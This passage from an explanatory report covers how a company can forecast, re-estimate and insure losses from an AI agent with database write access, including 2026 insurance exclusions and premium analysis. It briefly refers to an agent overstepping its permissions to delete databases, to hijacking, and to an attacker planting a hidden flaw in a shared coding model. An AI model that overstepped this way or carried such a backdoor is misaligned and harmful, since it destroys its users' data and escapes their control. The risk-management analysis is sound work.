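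Estimates of rare events can be roughly right even with very little data. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers in that position put the frequency of serious reactor incidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, while a government report of the time put it at one in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude. But that check needed the operating history of many reactors, and one company won't get comparable data from its own agent.

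The company can instead forecast things that happen often. Five runs touched canaries in the last half-year. If use and canary coverage stay the same, a 90% interval for the next half-year is one to ten runs, allowing for uncertainty in the rate. Fifteen runs would be strong evidence that something had changed or that the model was wrong. The company should write down these forecasts in advance and score them, as it would score its experts.

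| Part of the estimate | Forecast that the company can check | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Threat event frequency | Destructive commands the agent will attempt next quarter | Three months |
| Susceptibility | Share of planted bad commands that will get through | Days |
| Loss magnitude | Hours needed to restore a database in a drill | A day or two |
| Loss event frequency | Databases the agent will destroy | Years |

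Good forecasts of the first three make a badly wrong estimate less likely to go unnoticed, but they don't prove that the fourth is right.

Pooling records is the other way to save time. Fifteen similar companies would together collect 7.5 years of experience in six months, though they would learn less about shared faults if they all used the same model.

### When to estimate again

An estimate applies to a particular agent with particular permissions, so the company should decide in advance which events will trigger a new estimate. These should include a new model, a rewritten prompt, a new tool, a near miss in which only luck prevented a loss, and an observed count outside its forecast interval.

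The effect of some changes is easy to calculate. If the company gave write access to half of the agent's runs instead of a tenth, and losses rose in proportion, the rate would rise from 0.4 to 2 a year and the mean annual loss to more than $1 million. After a change of model, the cautious approach is to return to the prior until the new model has its own record.

Incident rates can also change without any obvious trigger. Trout and colleagues compared an index of public AI incidents with an index of AI use and found that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. They warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. But if rates can change that much in two years, the company should set an expiry date for its estimate.

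### How insurers responded in 2026

Many existing insurance policies cover losses from AI because they don't mention it, which is known as silent cover. Trout and colleagues report that silent cover made up over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026, and insurers had never priced it.

Some insurers are now excluding AI risk. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms in the United States, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that one excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, with a definition broad enough to include any trained model that can produce text or code. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes two narrower versions, one limited to personal and advertising injury and the other to a company's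 products and completed work.

Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* that there were 2,369 records of these exclusions across 49 states by the middle of the year. This count doesn't show how many customers have lost cover. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to supply underwriters with evidence on AI risk, told Hinton that insurers don't necessarily apply the exclusions they file. Jergler reports that insurers' actual use of the exclusions may not become clear until customers renew their policies.

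The exclusions probably matter less to the database company than these numbers suggest. General liability policies mostly cover claims by other people, while most of the cost of a deleted database would fall on the company itself. It would be more likely to claim on its cyber policy.

Cyber insurers have mostly been clarifying their policy wording instead of adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). QBE, for example, still covers conventional cyber incidents caused by AI. But most cyber policies are written for security events, such as unauthorised access, and an agent can delete a database using access the company gave it. If an agent working as designed makes a costly decision, some insurers may treat the loss as outside cyber cover. Executives have also discussed exclusions for cases where one model's failure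 affects many organisations.

Insurance is therefore more likely to cover the hijacking scenario than the overstepping scenario, even though the company loses the same data in both. The company should ask its insurer about each scenario in writing.

Professional liability policies are changing too. Research by the broker Willis found that, within a year, insurers had moved from not mentioning AI in these policies to either covering it explicitly or excluding it absolutely (cited in Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). In September, the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM published four AI loss scenarios, including a deepfake fraud and an outage at an AI provider, but none in which an agent damages its own user's systems. They wrote that each scenario would involve different policies but, as Hinton (2026) points out in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*,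 did not say which. John Doyle, who runs the broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (reported in Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

**Evidence from applicants.** The standard questions on a cyber insurance form may not reveal much about agents. Kenneally examined 357 public AI incidents and found that no standard cyber control would have helped in 329 of them (92%). The sample covers many kinds of AI harm, so the 92% is not a figure for agents, and Kenneally has a commercial interest in new kinds of evidence. The reasoning still applies to overstepping, since a password check doesn't test whether an authorised agent is making a sensible decision.

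Trout and colleagues want insurers to ask whether an agent carries out actions or only recommends them, how often human reviewers override it, and whether the company can show that it can reverse a bad change. They also recommend asking for incident logs and a procedure for reporting near misses. Applicants often answer questionnaires wrongly, so Trout and colleagues also want repeated technical tests, including chaos testing, in which engineers deliberately introduce faults to see whether the rest of the system contains them. A company that has built the estimate described here will already have much of this evidence.

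Human approval may protect less against losses in future. The broker Lockton has warned that insurers could assess and price autonomous transactions differently as human safeguards become less effective (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*).

**Shared incident data.** Trout and colleagues propose a shared incident database that would record the type of system, the harm, the estimated cost and the root cause, along with any available logs. They say that US antitrust law already allows insurers to pool claims data, and that the main obstacle to pooling is competition, since each insurer hopes its own data will give it a pricing advantage. They also doubt that developers will volunteer near misses that could damage their reputations, so they want governments to make companies disclose severe incidents.

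They point to anaesthesia, where insurers and doctors began pooling closed malpractice claims to find safer practices. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, although pooling was probably not the only cause. Estimating frequency from a shared database of agent incidents would also require the number of runs. Their preliminary list of fields omits this number, but they separately propose that, for pricing, insurers track customers' AI use.

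### What a premium reveals

An insurance premium is an outside estimate of risk from a company that will lose money if the estimate is badly wrong. *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution* (Woods, Moore and Simpson, 2021) inferred the distribution of cyber losses from 6,828 prices in 26 insurers' regulatory filings. The method relies on how the price changes with the amount of cover. In one insurer's price list, for example, raising the limit from $1 million to $2 million added 13% to the price, which suggests that the insurer expected few losses above $1 million. For the database agent, the second million would add about 25% to the average payout per loss. The comparison is rough because part of any premium covers fixed expenses, but it suggests that ordinary cyber prices may not suit this agent.

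The premium differs from the expected loss, however. Gen Re, which insures other insurers, gives a hypothetical example in which cyber policies cost $15,000 each and ordinary claims average $5,000 per policy. Using the premium to estimate those claims would give a figure three times too high. Premiums also change for reasons unrelated to risk. Woods and colleagues found that cyber insurance prices fell as more insurers entered the market.

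A premium is an even weaker guide to rare, very large losses. In Gen Re's example, 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant, and an attacker plants a hidden flaw in its model. Nobody can estimate the probability, but with a limit of $2 million per policy, the insurer could owe up to $8 billion. If the contract caps the payout for this kind of shared failure at $100,000 per policy, the insurer could owe at most $400 million. The insurer can therefore limit its loss through the contract without estimating the probability, and the customers bear the rest. In the earlier scenario where a faulty update deletes all six of the company's databases, a $100,000 payout would cover less than 5% of the $2.1 million loss.

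The database company can compare a quote with its own estimate if it estimates only what the policy would pay. At 0.4 losses a year, a policy that covered the part of each loss between $100,000 and $2 million would pay out about $133,000 a year on average. A quote of $60,000 might mean that the insurer expects fewer losses or is cutting prices to win customers. It might also mean that the policy doesn't cover data deletion by an agent with valid credentials, so the company should check the exclusions before it lowers its estimate.
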